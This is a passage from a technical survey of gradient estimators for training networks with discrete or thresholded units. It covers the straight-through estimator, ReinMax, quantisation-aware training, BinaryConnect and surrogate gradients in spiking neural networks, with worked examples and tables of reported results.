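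A newer method evaluates the loss only once per gradient estimate, whereas finite differences need more evaluations as the number of units grows. Sornwanee (2026), in *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective*, multiplies the loss by a weight that shrinks to zero as a unit's noisy score approaches its threshold. The product therefore has no jump at the threshold for ordinary differentiation to miss. The weights are chosen so that the product still has the correct average. The method includes REINFORCE as a special case and, like REINFORCE, does not use the loss's slope.

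### ReinMax and its successors

Liu and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with ReinMax, which keeps the low cost of the STE but reduces its bias. *Beyond ReinMax* explains it as a problem of measuring an area. The true derivative f(1) − f(0) is the area under the curve f′ between 0 and 1. The STE treats this area as a rectangle whose height is the slope at the value drawn. ReinMax treats it as a trapezoid, using the average of the slopes at both ends:

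½(f′(0) + f′(1))

The trapezoid rule is exact when f is quadratic, so ReinMax is second-order accurate, while the STE is only first-order accurate. In the example above, ReinMax gives (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.10, the true value. It can still fail on other losses. For random picks between the two landmarks, the end slopes are −3 and +3, so ReinMax averages zero, although the true slope is 1.

A single draw gives the slope at only one end. For a binary unit, ReinMax therefore returns f′(b)/(2P(b)), which gives more weight to the less likely end to make up for how rarely it is drawn. This is the same as the "1/2 estimator", an older method that Gu and colleagues included in their comparison. Dividing by a small probability occasionally produces large values. The next table applies the estimators to the quadratic example at p = 0.2, where the true derivative is +0.10.

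| Estimator | If b = 1 | If b = 0 | Average | Standard deviation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STE | +1.10 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.80 | None |
| REINFORCE | +1.51 | −0.25 | +0.10 | 0.71 | None |
| REINFORCE with 10 added to the loss | +51.5 | −12.8 | +0.10 | 25.7 | None |
| MuProp | +2.70 | −0.55 | +0.10 | 1.30 | One noise-free pass |
| ReinMax | +2.75 | −0.56 | +0.10 | 1.33 | None |

With one draw, the STE has a root mean squared error of 1.0, compared with 1.33 for ReinMax, even though the STE's average estimate has the wrong sign. ReinMax is more accurate when the estimate averages at least four draws. Training takes many small steps and so averages over many draws, which favours the estimator with less bias if the learning rate is low enough for the noise to average out.

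*Beyond ReinMax* reports a similar gap in a trained network. In a small image model with four hidden variables of eight options each, the standard deviation was 7.40 for ReinMax and 2.73 for the STE. ReinMax still reached a lower final training loss than the STE at all six model sizes, by 11 to 38 points on losses of roughly 100 to 140.

The same paper introduces two successors, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, which reduce the variance by averaging over the Gumbel noise that could have produced the drawn choice. One of them had the lowest training loss in five of the six model sizes. The improvement over ReinMax was always less than one point, and estimators that average this way run about three times slower. ReinMax was closest in direction to the exact gradient, followed by ReinMax-CV and then ReinMax-Rao, and all three were closer than the older estimators.

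Going beyond second order is hard. A parabola estimates the area better than a trapezoid but requires the slope halfway between two options, where a discrete model may have no meaningful output. A cubic avoids the midpoint but requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

Gourevitch and colleagues propose another 2026 successor, REDGE, which borrows from the diffusion models that generate images. It turns random noise into a choice over several small steps, using a formula that needs no training. With a single step, it reduces to the STE. With many fine steps, it approaches the exact discrete choice, but the derivative then vanishes on almost every draw, as it does for the Gumbel-softmax at a very low temperature. They recommend three to five steps, which leaves some bias but keeps the gradient usable.

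In tests that steered existing generative models towards a goal, the best estimator depended on the task. A weak Sudoku model solved about 1% of puzzles alone and 89% when steered with REDGE, compared with the mid-80s for the best older estimators and much less for the STE. When the puzzle was optimised directly, without the model, the best estimators solved more than 90%, but REDGE and the Gumbel-softmax did worse. In steering images towards a text prompt, REDGE and the STE did about equally well and ReinMax did much worse. Each image consists of 576 choices among 16,384 options, so ReinMax may have done worse because of its variance, although this wasn't tested.

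### Measured errors in deeper networks

Shekhovtsov and colleagues proposed an estimator called path sample-analytic (PSA) for networks with several layers of random units. PSA samples one output for every unit, then computes how the next layer's probabilities would change if each unit flipped. The backward pass uses these differences in place of slopes. For a single unit, this gives f(1) − f(0) exactly. In deeper networks, it is approximate, because flipping one unit changes many probabilities in the next layer at once, and PSA adds up their effects as if each change occurred alone.

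Replacing the differences in PSA with slopes gives the STE, so the STE can be derived for networks of any depth. The derivation requires the pseudo-derivative to be the slope of the curve that turns a pre-activation into a probability. With logistic noise, that slope is the sigmoid derivative. Shekhovtsov and colleagues found that using the clipped identity instead made the gradient much less accurate.

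The accuracy test used a network with three layers of five random units, small enough to compute the exact gradient. Early in training, PSA's error with a single sample was no worse than that of ARM, an advanced unbiased estimator, with 1,000 samples. The STE was always less accurate than PSA. The unbiased estimators kept improving with more samples, while the errors of PSA and the STE levelled off at their biases.

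They also computed the cosine similarity between each estimate and the exact gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way and negative when a small descent step using the estimate would increase the loss. Some estimators had a good chance of a negative value, either because strong bias could make them point the wrong way consistently or because high variance made them do so by chance. PSA had the highest similarity when only a few samples were used, as is usual in training.

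As the weak-connection example would suggest, the STE's disadvantage disappeared in a larger network, one with eight convolutional layers that trained about equally well with PSA and the STE on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The backward pass took 0.011 seconds per batch with the STE and 0.056 with PSA. The version with the clipped identity diverged in two of three settings. Even with baselines, REINFORCE and MuProp needed such small learning rates that 1,000 passes through the data achieved barely as much as 10 passes with the biased estimators. The learning rates were constant, and an automatic search chose most of them from the first five passes. For REINFORCE and MuProp with baselines, the automatic rates made training diverge, so Shekhovtsov and colleagues also set lower ones by hand. More careful tuning might narrow the gaps.

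Shekhovtsov and colleagues note that units become more certain as a network converges, which can increase the bias of PSA while unbiased estimators become more accurate. In the single-unit formula, the size of the error c(p − ½) likewise grows as p approaches 0 or 1. An STE that works well early on can therefore be least reliable near the end of training, when units are settling into being on or off.

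## With a fixed threshold, what does the method minimise?

A fixed threshold, unlike a random unit, has no random draws to average over, so the training loss has zero gradient almost everywhere. The STE still moves the weights, often to a much lower loss, so it must be following the slope of some other function. For several small models, theorists have identified that function exactly or nearly exactly, and it differs from model to model.

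### The average loss over unlimited data

With unlimited data, the average loss is smooth in the weights even though each example's loss is a staircase, as in the filter example. In *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets*, Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) asked whether the STE update moves the weights in a direction that lowers this average, which they call the population loss. Their network splits an input into m patches, multiplies each patch by the same weight vector w, and applies a step function with its threshold at zero. It then sums the results, weighted by the second-layer weights v. A "teacher" network of the same form, with weights w* and v*, produces the labels. The loss is half the squared error, and the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers.

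The simplest case has one patch, with v fixed at its correct value of 1. Scaling w doesn't change the step's output, so only the angle φ between w and w* matters. The network and its teacher disagree on a fraction φ/π of the inputs, which makes the population loss φ/2π. Its gradient comes only from inputs exactly on the boundary, and following it turns w straight towards w*. The identity STE instead uses every input on which the two disagree. If w* has length 1, its average is

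(w/|w| − w*)/√(2π)

Subtracting this average also moves w towards w*. The angle between the average and the true gradient is exactly φ/2, which is always below 90°, so the update is always in a descent direction. The table gives the values for |w| = 1.

| Angle φ | Population loss | Length of true gradient | Length of STE average | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170° | 0.472 | 0.159 | 0.795 | 85° |
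| 90° | 0.250 | 0.159 | 0.564 | 45° |
| 30° | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.207 | 15° |
| 10° | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.070 | 5° |

The STE average has the wrong length almost everywhere, but its direction improves as w approaches the right answer.

Yin and colleagues proved a more general result, for any number of patches and a trainable v, with two other pseudo-derivatives. The first is the slope of a ReLU, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The second is the slope of a clipped ReLU, which is 1 only between 0 and 1. With either, the expected update for w never points uphill on the population loss. If the learning rate is small enough and w stays away from zero, this loss falls at every step until training reaches a saddle point or a minimum, possibly only a local one. The proof also works for other input distributions that are the same in every direction.

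The identity STE meets the same condition on direction, but it doesn't always stop at a minimum. The population loss can have a poor local minimum where w points in the opposite direction to w*. With two or more patches, the identity update is generally not zero there, so training can approach this point and then drift away as the loss rises. Leaving this poor minimum could be an advantage, and the identity update is zero at the correct weights.

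The evidence that this instability causes harm is experimental. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, with activations rounded to 4 bits. It reached validation accuracies of 86.6% with the ReLU STE and 91.2% with the clipped-ReLU STE. They then continued training from each solution with the identity STE and a learning rate of only 0.00001. Training loss and validation error rose significantly within 20 passes through the data, and further training at normal learning rates ended at a much worse solution.

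### How many examples it takes

In practice, training uses a finite dataset, whose average loss is again a staircase with zero slope. In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) worked out how much data the STE needs in a similar network whose weights are also binary. Each of the n entries of w is +1/√n or −1/√n, depending on the sign of a stored real number. The second layer is fixed and known. In the backward pass, they used the slope of the ReLU for the activations and that of the identity for the signs of the weights.

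Their main estimate is that, with N examples, the STE gradient is close to

|v|²(w − w*)/(2√(2π))

with an error in each coordinate that shrinks like √(n/N). This holds for all 2ⁿ possible weight vectors at once. The expression is the slope of a multiple of |w − w*|², so with enough data the update follows a bowl centred on the correct weights.

By this estimate, only the error term moves a stored number while its sign is right, but a much stronger push moves it back when its sign is wrong. If the error is at most a tenth of that push, each wrong sign lasts one step and is followed by at least eight steps with the right sign. Averaging the binary weights over the whole run and taking the sign of the average therefore recovers w* exactly, and a number of examples proportional to n² is enough.

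The current weights, as opposed to their average, equal w* only when all n signs are right at once. Jeong and colleagues proved that this happens repeatedly if the number of examples is proportional to n⁴. Their simulations suggest that about n² examples are enough here too, though with a larger constant.

If the labels contain noise, the weights don't stay at w*. The noise leaves a non-zero gradient there, so the stored numbers drift until a sign flips, and then the push brings it back. Jeong and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least about one half over the choice of dataset, the weights also leave w* repeatedly. They consider this useful, because a method that rounded the stored numbers after every small step would never leave its starting point. But the weights at the last step may therefore be worse than those a few steps earlier.

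### A two-layer network that trains as a perceptron

For one kind of network, the STE follows a known function exactly, for any data. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, studies a network with m step units, whose output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ H(wⱼ·x)

Each aⱼ is fixed at +1 or −1, and both signs occur. The label y is also +1 or −1, and the loss is the hinge loss, max(0, c − y f(x)), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least c. Training uses the identity STE, one example at a time, and updates only the first-layer weights wⱼ, which all start at zero.

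When the loss on an example is positive, the update adds η y aⱼ x/√m to wⱼ, where η is the learning rate. Apart from the sign aⱼ, every unit receives the same vector. Since all units start at zero, they remain copies of a single vector u:

wⱼ = aⱼu/√m

The first-layer weight matrix therefore has rank one throughout training. An input with u·x > 0 switches on exactly the units with aⱼ = +1, and an input with u·x < 0 switches on exactly those with aⱼ = −1. Apart from ties at u·x = 0, the network has only two possible outputs, one positive and one negative.

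Ying then assumes that both outputs are at least c in size. With equal numbers of positive and negative units, this needs only m ≥ 4c², or four units when c = 1. The loss is then zero whenever the sign of u·x is right, so u changes only after a mistake or a tie:

u ← u + ηyx

This is the perceptron rule. It is also exactly a step of subgradient descent, which is gradient descent extended to functions with kinks, on the loss

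max(0, −y u·x)

This loss is convex in u, so it has no poor local minima. It differs from the loss reported during training. The same loss applies to the single-patch example above, because averaging it over Gaussian inputs gives (|u| − u·w*)/√(2π), whose gradient equals the average of the identity STE's gradient estimate.

Ying presents the link to the perceptron as already known. The new results concern generalisation to examples outside the training set. The first bounds the expected convex loss of a weighted average of the vectors u after n² updates on examples drawn at random from a set of n. On new data, this loss exceeds that of any fixed alternative by at most a constant times 1/√n, provided that the learning rate suits that alternative. The inputs need only have bounded length, and the bound does not assume Gaussian inputs or a teacher.

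However, we can infer little about accuracy from this bound. The convex loss is already zero at u = 0, where training starts, and halving u halves the loss without changing any classification. Ying notes that a low value of this loss doesn't by itself imply few classification errors.

The second result does bound classification errors, but it needs a stronger assumption, that some plane through the origin separates the two classes with a margin γ. If no input is longer than R, the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² mistakes in one pass through n examples. A vector u picked at random from that pass has an expected error rate of at most R²/(γ²n) on new examples, and a majority vote over all the vectors from the pass has at most twice that. For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, these bounds are 1% and 2%. No method can have a worst-case bound in terms of R, γ and n that is better by more than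 a constant factor.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the final u, which most people would keep. Ying also describes a case where replacing one training example reverses the final classifier's predictions on some inputs, even though the same plane separates both datasets with a wide margin.

The limitation of this exact theory is that the network is only a linear classifier. It decides by the sign of u·x, however many units it has. For example, it can't learn the rule "exactly one of these two inputs is on", although five units with suitable weights and a constant input could represent it.

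Random starting weights remove the exact copies but only partly solve the problem. The identity update doesn't depend on a unit's own pre-activation, so all units with the same aⱼ still receive identical updates, and the differences between their weights never change. A pseudo-derivative that varies with the pre-activation can give these units different updates.

### Binary weights as running totals

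The identity STE has another exact interpretation when the threshold acts on a weight. BinaryConnect (Courbariaux and colleagues, 2015), the method behind most networks with binary weights, stores a real number for each weight and applies the gradient to it. *ProxQuant* (Bai, Wang and Liberty, 2018) observed that this is identical to an older algorithm called dual averaging. The stored number is its starting value minus the sum of all past gradients, each multiplied by its learning rate, and the weight is the allowed value nearest to the stored number. Dual averaging has well-understood guarantees when the loss and the set of allowed values are both convex, but the set {−1, +1} is not convex.

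Bai and colleagues show what can go wrong with two convex functions of one weight:

f₁(x) = |x + 0.5| − 0.5 and f₂(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.5

The best binary weight is −1 for f₁ and +1 for f₂. But both functions have a slope of −1 at x = −1 and +1 at x = +1, and BinaryConnect uses only the slopes at these two points, so it behaves identically on both functions and must fail on at least one. It settles on neither value, because the stored number falls until it crosses zero when the weight is +1, then rises until it crosses back when the weight is −1.

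More generally, BinaryConnect can stay at a set of weights only if the gradient there pushes every stored number further from zero. If the loss along some weight is lowest strictly between −1 and +1, as it often is, the gradient pushes the stored number for that weight towards zero from both sides. Bai and colleagues therefore call the condition for reaching any fixed point very stringent. Their alternative, ProxQuant, computes gradients at the real-valued weights and gradually pulls those weights towards −1 or +1. It outperformed the best earlier results on binary weights and matched them on weights with more bits.

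Later work tried to recover an objective for methods of this kind. *Demystifying and Generalizing BinaryConnect* (Dockhorn, Yu and colleagues, 2021) placed dual averaging within a broader family of algorithms and proved convergence properties for a generalisation of BinaryConnect. *Understanding Neural Network Binarization with Forward and Backward Proximal Quantizers* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended this to other pseudo-derivatives and derived a test for whether a forward function and a pseudo-derivative together fit a single objective. The sign function with the clipped identity passes the test, and the method is then BinaryConnect on a network that applies a hard tanh to its weights, with an added penalty that depends on the weights. BNN+, which pairs the sign function with a smoother, bump-shaped pseudo-derivative, fails the test, and Lu and colleagues could not find an objective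 for it.

This difference had little effect on accuracy. Networks with binary weights, fine-tuned on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs), reached 71.4% accuracy with the clipped identity and 70.2% with BNN+. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the gap was less than 0.1 points.

### Weights that settle on the rounding threshold

Quantised networks often allow more than two values per weight, such as the eight that 3 bits can encode. The forward pass rounds each stored weight to the nearest allowed value, and the backward pass computes gradients as if there were no rounding. Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) found in *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* that many weights never settle under this rule.

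Suppose a single weight can take the values 0 and 1, so the rounding threshold is 0.5, and the loss is ½(q − 0.75)², where q is the rounded weight. The loss is lowest at q = 1. When the stored weight w is above 0.5, the STE gradient is 0.25 and w falls. When w is below 0.5, the gradient is −0.75 and w rises three times as fast. So w moves back and forth across 0.5, and q equals 1 for three steps out of every four. With a lower learning rate, w moves less at each step, but q flips just as often.

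Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan (2025), in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization*, split the STE gradient for a linear model into two parts. For this example, they are

(w − 0.75) + (q − w)

The first part is the ordinary gradient without rounding. The second pushes w away from the nearest allowed value and towards the nearest threshold. Integrating both gives the function that the STE descends:

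½(w − 0.75)² − ½(w − q)²

This function equals the true loss at the two allowed values, 0.281 at w = 0 and 0.031 at w = 1. Between them it is V-shaped, with a minimum of −0.094 at w = 0.5. Here the STE does minimise a function, but the minimum is at the rounding threshold, where a tiny change in w changes the weight the network uses.

The rounded weight equals 1 three quarters of the time and 0 one quarter of the time, so its average is the ideal 0.75. But a trained network keeps only one of these values. If training stops at a random moment, the expected squared error is 0.1875, three times the 0.0625 from rounding the ideal weight to 1. If the ideal weight were 0.9, the expected squared error would be nine times that from rounding.

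Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, derived the same penalty for linear regression with very many weights. As the number of weights grows, they show, the random path of training approaches the solution of a differential equation with only two variables, the overlap between the learned and true weights and the size of the learned weights. When all the true weights are equal and the learning rate is very small, quantising the weights adds a final error proportional to

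Δ²p(1 − p)

Here Δ is the gap between allowed values, and p is the position of the ideal weight within that gap, from 0 to 1. This expression is the variance of a weight that takes the upper value with probability p. The STE leaves out the same term, p(1 − p), for a random unit with a quadratic loss. A fixed rounding rule combined with the STE therefore behaves much like random rounding.

The equation also predicts that the error plateaus and then drops sharply, so someone who watches only the early loss might stop training too soon. The length of the plateau depends on the range of allowed values. With 3-bit weights, a range that was too narrow slowed learning and left a higher final error. The predictions closely matched simulations with 900 weights. However, the derivation assumes that training uses each example only once, that the inputs are Gaussian, and that the weights are random in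 every direction except that of the true answer.

Nagel and colleagues measured how much oscillation reduced accuracy in a full-size network, MobileNetV2, trained on ImageNet with 3-bit weights. At the end of training, about 5% of the weights were still oscillating, and accuracy was 65.0%, compared with 71.7% for the unquantised network. Most of the loss occurred because the network keeps running averages of the mean and variance of each layer's outputs for use after training, and the oscillating weights made these averages inaccurate. Recomputing them on a small amount of data raised accuracy to 69.5%. In ResNet-18, where each output depends on many more weights, the same correction raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

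The flipping also left individual weights at poor values. Nagel and colleagues searched for a better choice between the two values of each oscillating weight in the trained MobileNetV2, and accuracy rose from 69.5% to 70.1%. Freezing weights during training once they oscillated too often gave 70.3%, and adding a penalty that pulled stored weights towards allowed values gave 70.4%. Both methods worked best when they became stricter as training went on, because suppressing oscillation too strongly early on reduced the final accuracy.

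Wenshøj and colleagues argue that oscillation makes this kind of training work. They trained networks without rounding in the forward pass and added a penalty designed only to push weights towards the thresholds. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, this matched the accuracy of ordinary quantised training at 3 bits and above. Accuracy also stayed close to the unquantised network's when they later rounded the weights to more bits than the penalty was set for. This could be because a weight that keeps crossing a threshold forces the rest of the network to work with either value.

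The two findings are compatible if oscillation helps while the network is still adapting but does harm when training stops. The results on early suppression support this. The architectures also differ. MobileNetV2 has layers in which a few weights determine each output, so one flip matters more there.

### From small models to large networks

Yin and colleagues' experiments directly test whether a proof for a small network predicts what happens in a larger one. In their two-layer model, the ReLU and clipped-ReLU slopes have the same guarantee. The next table gives validation accuracy for deeper image classifiers with rounded activations. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

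| Network and dataset | Activation bits | Identity | ReLU slope | Clipped-ReLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |

In the shallow LeNet-5, the two slopes perform equally well, as the theory suggests. But in ResNet-20 with 2-bit activations, the ReLU slope is 40 points worse and hardly better than the identity, so a guarantee for one layer of thresholds didn't carry over to a deep stack of them. Conversely, BNN+ has no known objective and still trains almost as well as methods that have one. A convergence theorem of this sort is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a large network to train well.

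The assumptions about data also matter. Jeong and colleagues repeated their recovery experiment with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and with inputs that were randomly 0 or 1. The STE usually failed to find the correct weights, and more data didn't help. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation improved recovery considerably. A small binary network for MNIST reached a training accuracy of about 30% without this normalisation and about 96% with it. Anyone training through a threshold can easily check whether the values entering the thresholded layer are centred and similarly scaled. The other assumptions, such as a teacher of the same form or a separating plane, are hard to check in a large network and probably false.

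The oscillation result is the most likely to apply at scale. Oscillation requires only a loss that pushes a stored parameter towards the threshold from both sides, and Nagel and colleagues observed it in a network trained on ImageNet. It should therefore occur in other models that apply a threshold directly to a parameter, such as the circuit masks described earlier, unless something else keeps the parameters away from the threshold. Whether a switch near its threshold ends up on or off may depend only on when training stopped. Comparing masks saved at several late training steps would show which switches are still changing.

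## Do the shape of the surrogate and the depth of the network matter?

The exact objectives above apply to models with a single layer of thresholds or to networks that round their weights. Spiking neural networks are the best-studied case with many layers of thresholded units. A spiking neuron keeps a running total of its input, called the membrane potential, which gradually decays. When the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron emits a spike (a single 1) and the potential resets.

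### From one noisy neuron to several layers

Gygax and Zenke begin with a single neuron, without leak or reset, that fires at random with probability σ(β(u − θ)), where u is the membrane potential and a larger β means less noise. The neuron's average output equals this probability, so a surrogate with the same shape and β as the noise gives the exact derivative of the average output. The gradient of the loss can still be biased, as it was for the single random unit earlier.

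With several layers, the match no longer guarantees that even the derivative of the average output is exact. The chain rule multiplies one slope per layer, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are independent. These slopes aren't independent, because each layer's slope depends on which neurons fired in the layer before. A surrogate gradient takes the spikes from one run as given and treats each neuron as if it were alone, which makes it a smoothed stochastic derivative. In the earlier example of a two-unit chain, this gave 0.42 when the true derivative was 0.76.

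Most spiking networks have no noise, which corresponds to an infinite β. The matching surrogate would be infinitely steep, and training becomes unstable as the surrogate approaches that limit. Researchers therefore use a much gentler slope, so the surrogate in the backward pass matches a far noisier neuron than the one in the network.

Gygax and Zenke trained both kinds of network on Spiking Heidelberg Digits, a dataset of spoken English and German digits converted to spikes. The networks had three hidden layers, and each result is an average over six runs. Validation accuracy was 97.2% with noise and 94.7% without. Test accuracy, measured on speakers absent from the training data, was 85.1% with noise and 84.3% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The networks trained with noise did equally well when the noise was switched off, but those trained without it did badly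 when it was switched on. The noise in this experiment followed a sigmoid while the surrogate was the fast sigmoid, so good results didn't require the exact match recommended in theory.

In a second task, 200 output neurons had to reproduce a picture as a pattern of spikes. The noise-free network was slightly better than the noisy one at timing spikes to the millisecond, but the two were equal on a measure that tolerates small timing errors.

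### A surrogate with the wrong sign

A network of hard thresholds has no useful true gradient to compare with a surrogate. Gygax and Zenke therefore built a small network from very steep sigmoids (β = 100) and replaced their slopes in the backward pass with those of a gentler sigmoid (β = 25). A weight w feeds one unit, which feeds two others, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. The table shows each path's contribution to the derivative with respect to w, leaving out positive factors that both paths share.

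| Path | Product of weights | Slope, β = 100 | Contribution | Slope, β = 25 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the output | +0.05 | 0.070 | +0.004 | 0.227 | +0.011 |
| Lowers the output | −0.10 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 0.173 | −0.017 |
| Total | | | +0.003 | | −0.006 |

In the forward pass, the unit on the path that lowers the output is almost fully on, so a small change in w hardly affects it. The gentler surrogate gives both units a non-negligible derivative, and the lowering path dominates because its weights are larger. The surrogate derivative is therefore negative, even though raising w increases the output.

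### Why there may be no loss behind the surrogate

A wrong sign could mean that the surrogate is the gradient of some other loss. A standard test is to check whether, for any two parameters w and v, the derivative for w changes with v at the same rate as the derivative for v changes with w. These rates must be equal if the derivatives come from a smooth loss, because both are the same second derivative of that loss. Equivalently, the changes in loss that the derivatives predict must sum to zero around any closed loop, because the loss is the same at the start and end.

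A network with one step unit and output v × H(w) shows how this fails. The loss is the output itself, and the pseudo-derivative is a rectangle of width 1 and height 1. For w between 0 and 0.5, the surrogate derivative with respect to w is v, which changes with v at a rate of 1, but the derivative with respect to v is H(w) = 1, which doesn't change with w. The next table follows a loop that starts and ends at w = 0.1 and v = 1.

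| Step | Change predicted by the surrogate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| w from 0.1 to 0.3, with v = 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| v from 1 to 2, with w = 0.3 | +1.0 | +1 |
| w from 0.3 to 0.1, with v = 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| v from 2 to 1, with w = 0.1 | −1.0 | −1 |
| Total | −0.2 | 0 |

No function of w and v can have these derivatives. But if v is fixed, the surrogate is the derivative of a function of w, a ramp multiplied by v. This helps explain why Ying could find an exact objective for a two-layer network whose weights after the thresholds were fixed.

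Gygax and Zenke ran the loop test numerically on their small network, moving its parameters around a circle in a randomly chosen plane. The true derivatives of the sigmoid version added up to zero, but the surrogate derivatives didn't. The discrepancy persisted with smaller steps, so it wasn't a numerical error. They conclude that surrogate gradients are in general not the gradients of any loss, and that training with them need not end at a local minimum. This corrects the view expressed in 2019 by Neftci and colleagues, including Zenke, who described a surrogate loss that "remains virtual" because nobody computes it.

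Work on extremely wide networks is consistent with this. Under ordinary gradient descent, the neural tangent kernel is a symmetric table of numbers that describes how training on one example changes the output on another. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) derives a version for surrogate gradients and finds that it is generally not symmetric, so training on example A can change the output on B more than training on B changes the output on A.

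A smooth forward pass would give a real gradient, but of a different network, as with the soft values described earlier. Nicholson (2026) trains networks this way in *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, proves that the training converges under certain assumptions, and tests the trained weights with hard spikes.

### How slope and depth interact

The size of the gradient also depends on the surrogate, and the effect compounds from layer to layer. Ledinauskas, Ruseckas and colleagues (2020), in *Training Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, derived this by assuming that the gradient's components are independent and average zero. Under these assumptions, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by the average square of the pseudo-derivative and by a factor from the weights. Over ten layers, a combined factor of 0.5 shrinks the variance about a thousandfold, and a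 factor of 2 increases it about a thousandfold. For a fast sigmoid of height 1, the average square is roughly proportional to 1/(βσ), where β is the steepness and σ here is the spread of the membrane potentials.

In an 18-layer image classifier, their gradients exploded at β = 1 and vanished at β = 100. They also trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With β fixed at 100, a value taken from published code, accuracy was already falling at five layers. By tuning β until the two halves of the network had gradients of similar size, they trained a 50-layer network to 58.5% accuracy. Spiking networks that other researchers had converted from trained ordinary networks reached about 71%.

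Even with tuning, accuracy eventually fell as Ledinauskas and colleagues added layers, including when the gradients neither exploded nor vanished. They suggest that the gap between the real loss and whatever training with the surrogate minimises grows with depth, but they did not test this. The architectures, which they took from non-spiking networks, may also have been unsuitable.

In *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues (2025) measured the gradient's direction as well as its size. They used fast sigmoids of height 1 with slopes from 1 to 100 in a network with four layers of 64 neurons. Shallow slopes kept the gradient larger as it passed back through the layers, but its cosine similarity to the gradient from the steepest surrogate fell towards zero. In the layers furthest from the output,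 the directions of the two gradients were almost unrelated.

The measurement uses the steepest surrogate as a stand-in for a true gradient, which doesn't exist here. It therefore shows that the gradients from gentle and steep surrogates differ more in deeper networks, but not how wrong either one is. Van den Berghe and colleagues describe the gentle surrogate's updates in deep networks as essentially random. But for a given noise-free network and batch of data, the surrogate returns the same gradient every time, so the mismatch is better understood as a difference in bias.

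They then trained spiking networks to control a small simulated drone. When the network learned by copying another controller's actions (supervised learning), the slope made little difference. In reinforcement learning, where the network learns from rewards for its own actions, gentle or scheduled slopes improved performance by a factor of 2.1. Networks trained with a schedule that steepened the surrogate reached a set reward 4.5 times faster than those with a fixed slope of 100, but they did not always perform best at the end of training.

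Van den Berghe and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration, because less accurate updates lead the drone to try more varied actions. Gentle slopes also enlarge the gradient in the early layers, which could explain the faster learning even if inaccuracy has no benefit. Comparing slopes after matching the size of the gradient in each layer would help separate the two explanations.

### Why shape often seems not to matter

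In *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function*, Zenke and Vogels (2021) found that the exact shape of the surrogate had little effect on the best accuracy. Their main task was to sort artificial spike patterns into ten classes. Each of 20 inputs fired once per pattern, so only the timing carried information. They compared the fast sigmoid, the sigmoid derivative and a triangle, each over a grid of slopes and learning rates. All three reached about the same maximum accuracy with one or two hidden layers, but the fast sigmoid worked over the widest range of slopes and the triangle over the narrowest.

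A constant pseudo-derivative reduced accuracy to about that of a network with no hidden layer, which could not solve the task. Spyx's *Surrogate Gradient Function Comparison*, a tutorial for a spiking-network library, shows a similar pattern on the spoken digits. After a short training run, five bump-shaped surrogates reached 26% to 32% accuracy, while a variant labelled "STE" reached 4.7%, about chance for 20 classes. That comparison used one random seed and slightly different learning rates.

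Zenke and Vogels also found that the surrogate's height could matter a great deal. They compared a fast sigmoid of height 1 with one of height β, which approaches the step's true derivative as β grows. Both worked well if the backward pass ignored the neuron's reset. When gradients passed through the reset, the taller surrogate did worse, especially in deeper networks. When gradients passed through recurrent connections, which feed a layer's spikes back into itself, its accuracy fell to chance even with one hidden layer. In both cases, the pseudo-derivative multiplies the gradient again at every time step, so a long input has much the same effect as a deep network.

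Herranz-Celotti and Rouat (2022), in *Stabilizing Spiking Neuron Training*, found that the surrogate's shape mattered more as the task or the neuron model became more complex. They compared six surrogates, all with a height of 1 and an area of 1, in networks with two recurrent layers. When the task was to predict the next word from a vocabulary of 10,000, the rectangle failed at most learning rates. With simple neurons, the triangle did about as well as an exponential surrogate, but it failed with a spiking version of the LSTM, a unit with learned gates. The fast sigmoid was the most reliable overall.

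The two sets of results are compatible, because Zenke and Vogels tuned the slope for each shape and reported the best settings, while Herranz-Celotti and Rouat kept the slope fixed in their comparison and included learning rates that suited some shapes poorly. A difficult shape can still do very well once tuned. On the word task, Herranz-Celotti and Rouat used the triangle to reach a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 114, the best result for a spiking network at the time, down from 138.

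### Rounded weights and thresholded activations

Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* that the surrogate's shape is almost irrelevant, but their argument applies only to thresholds on weights. In networks with rounded weights, like those described earlier, the pseudo-derivative only changes how fast each stored weight moves between two rounding thresholds. The identity STE can reproduce the same crossings with a different learning rate and different starting weights.

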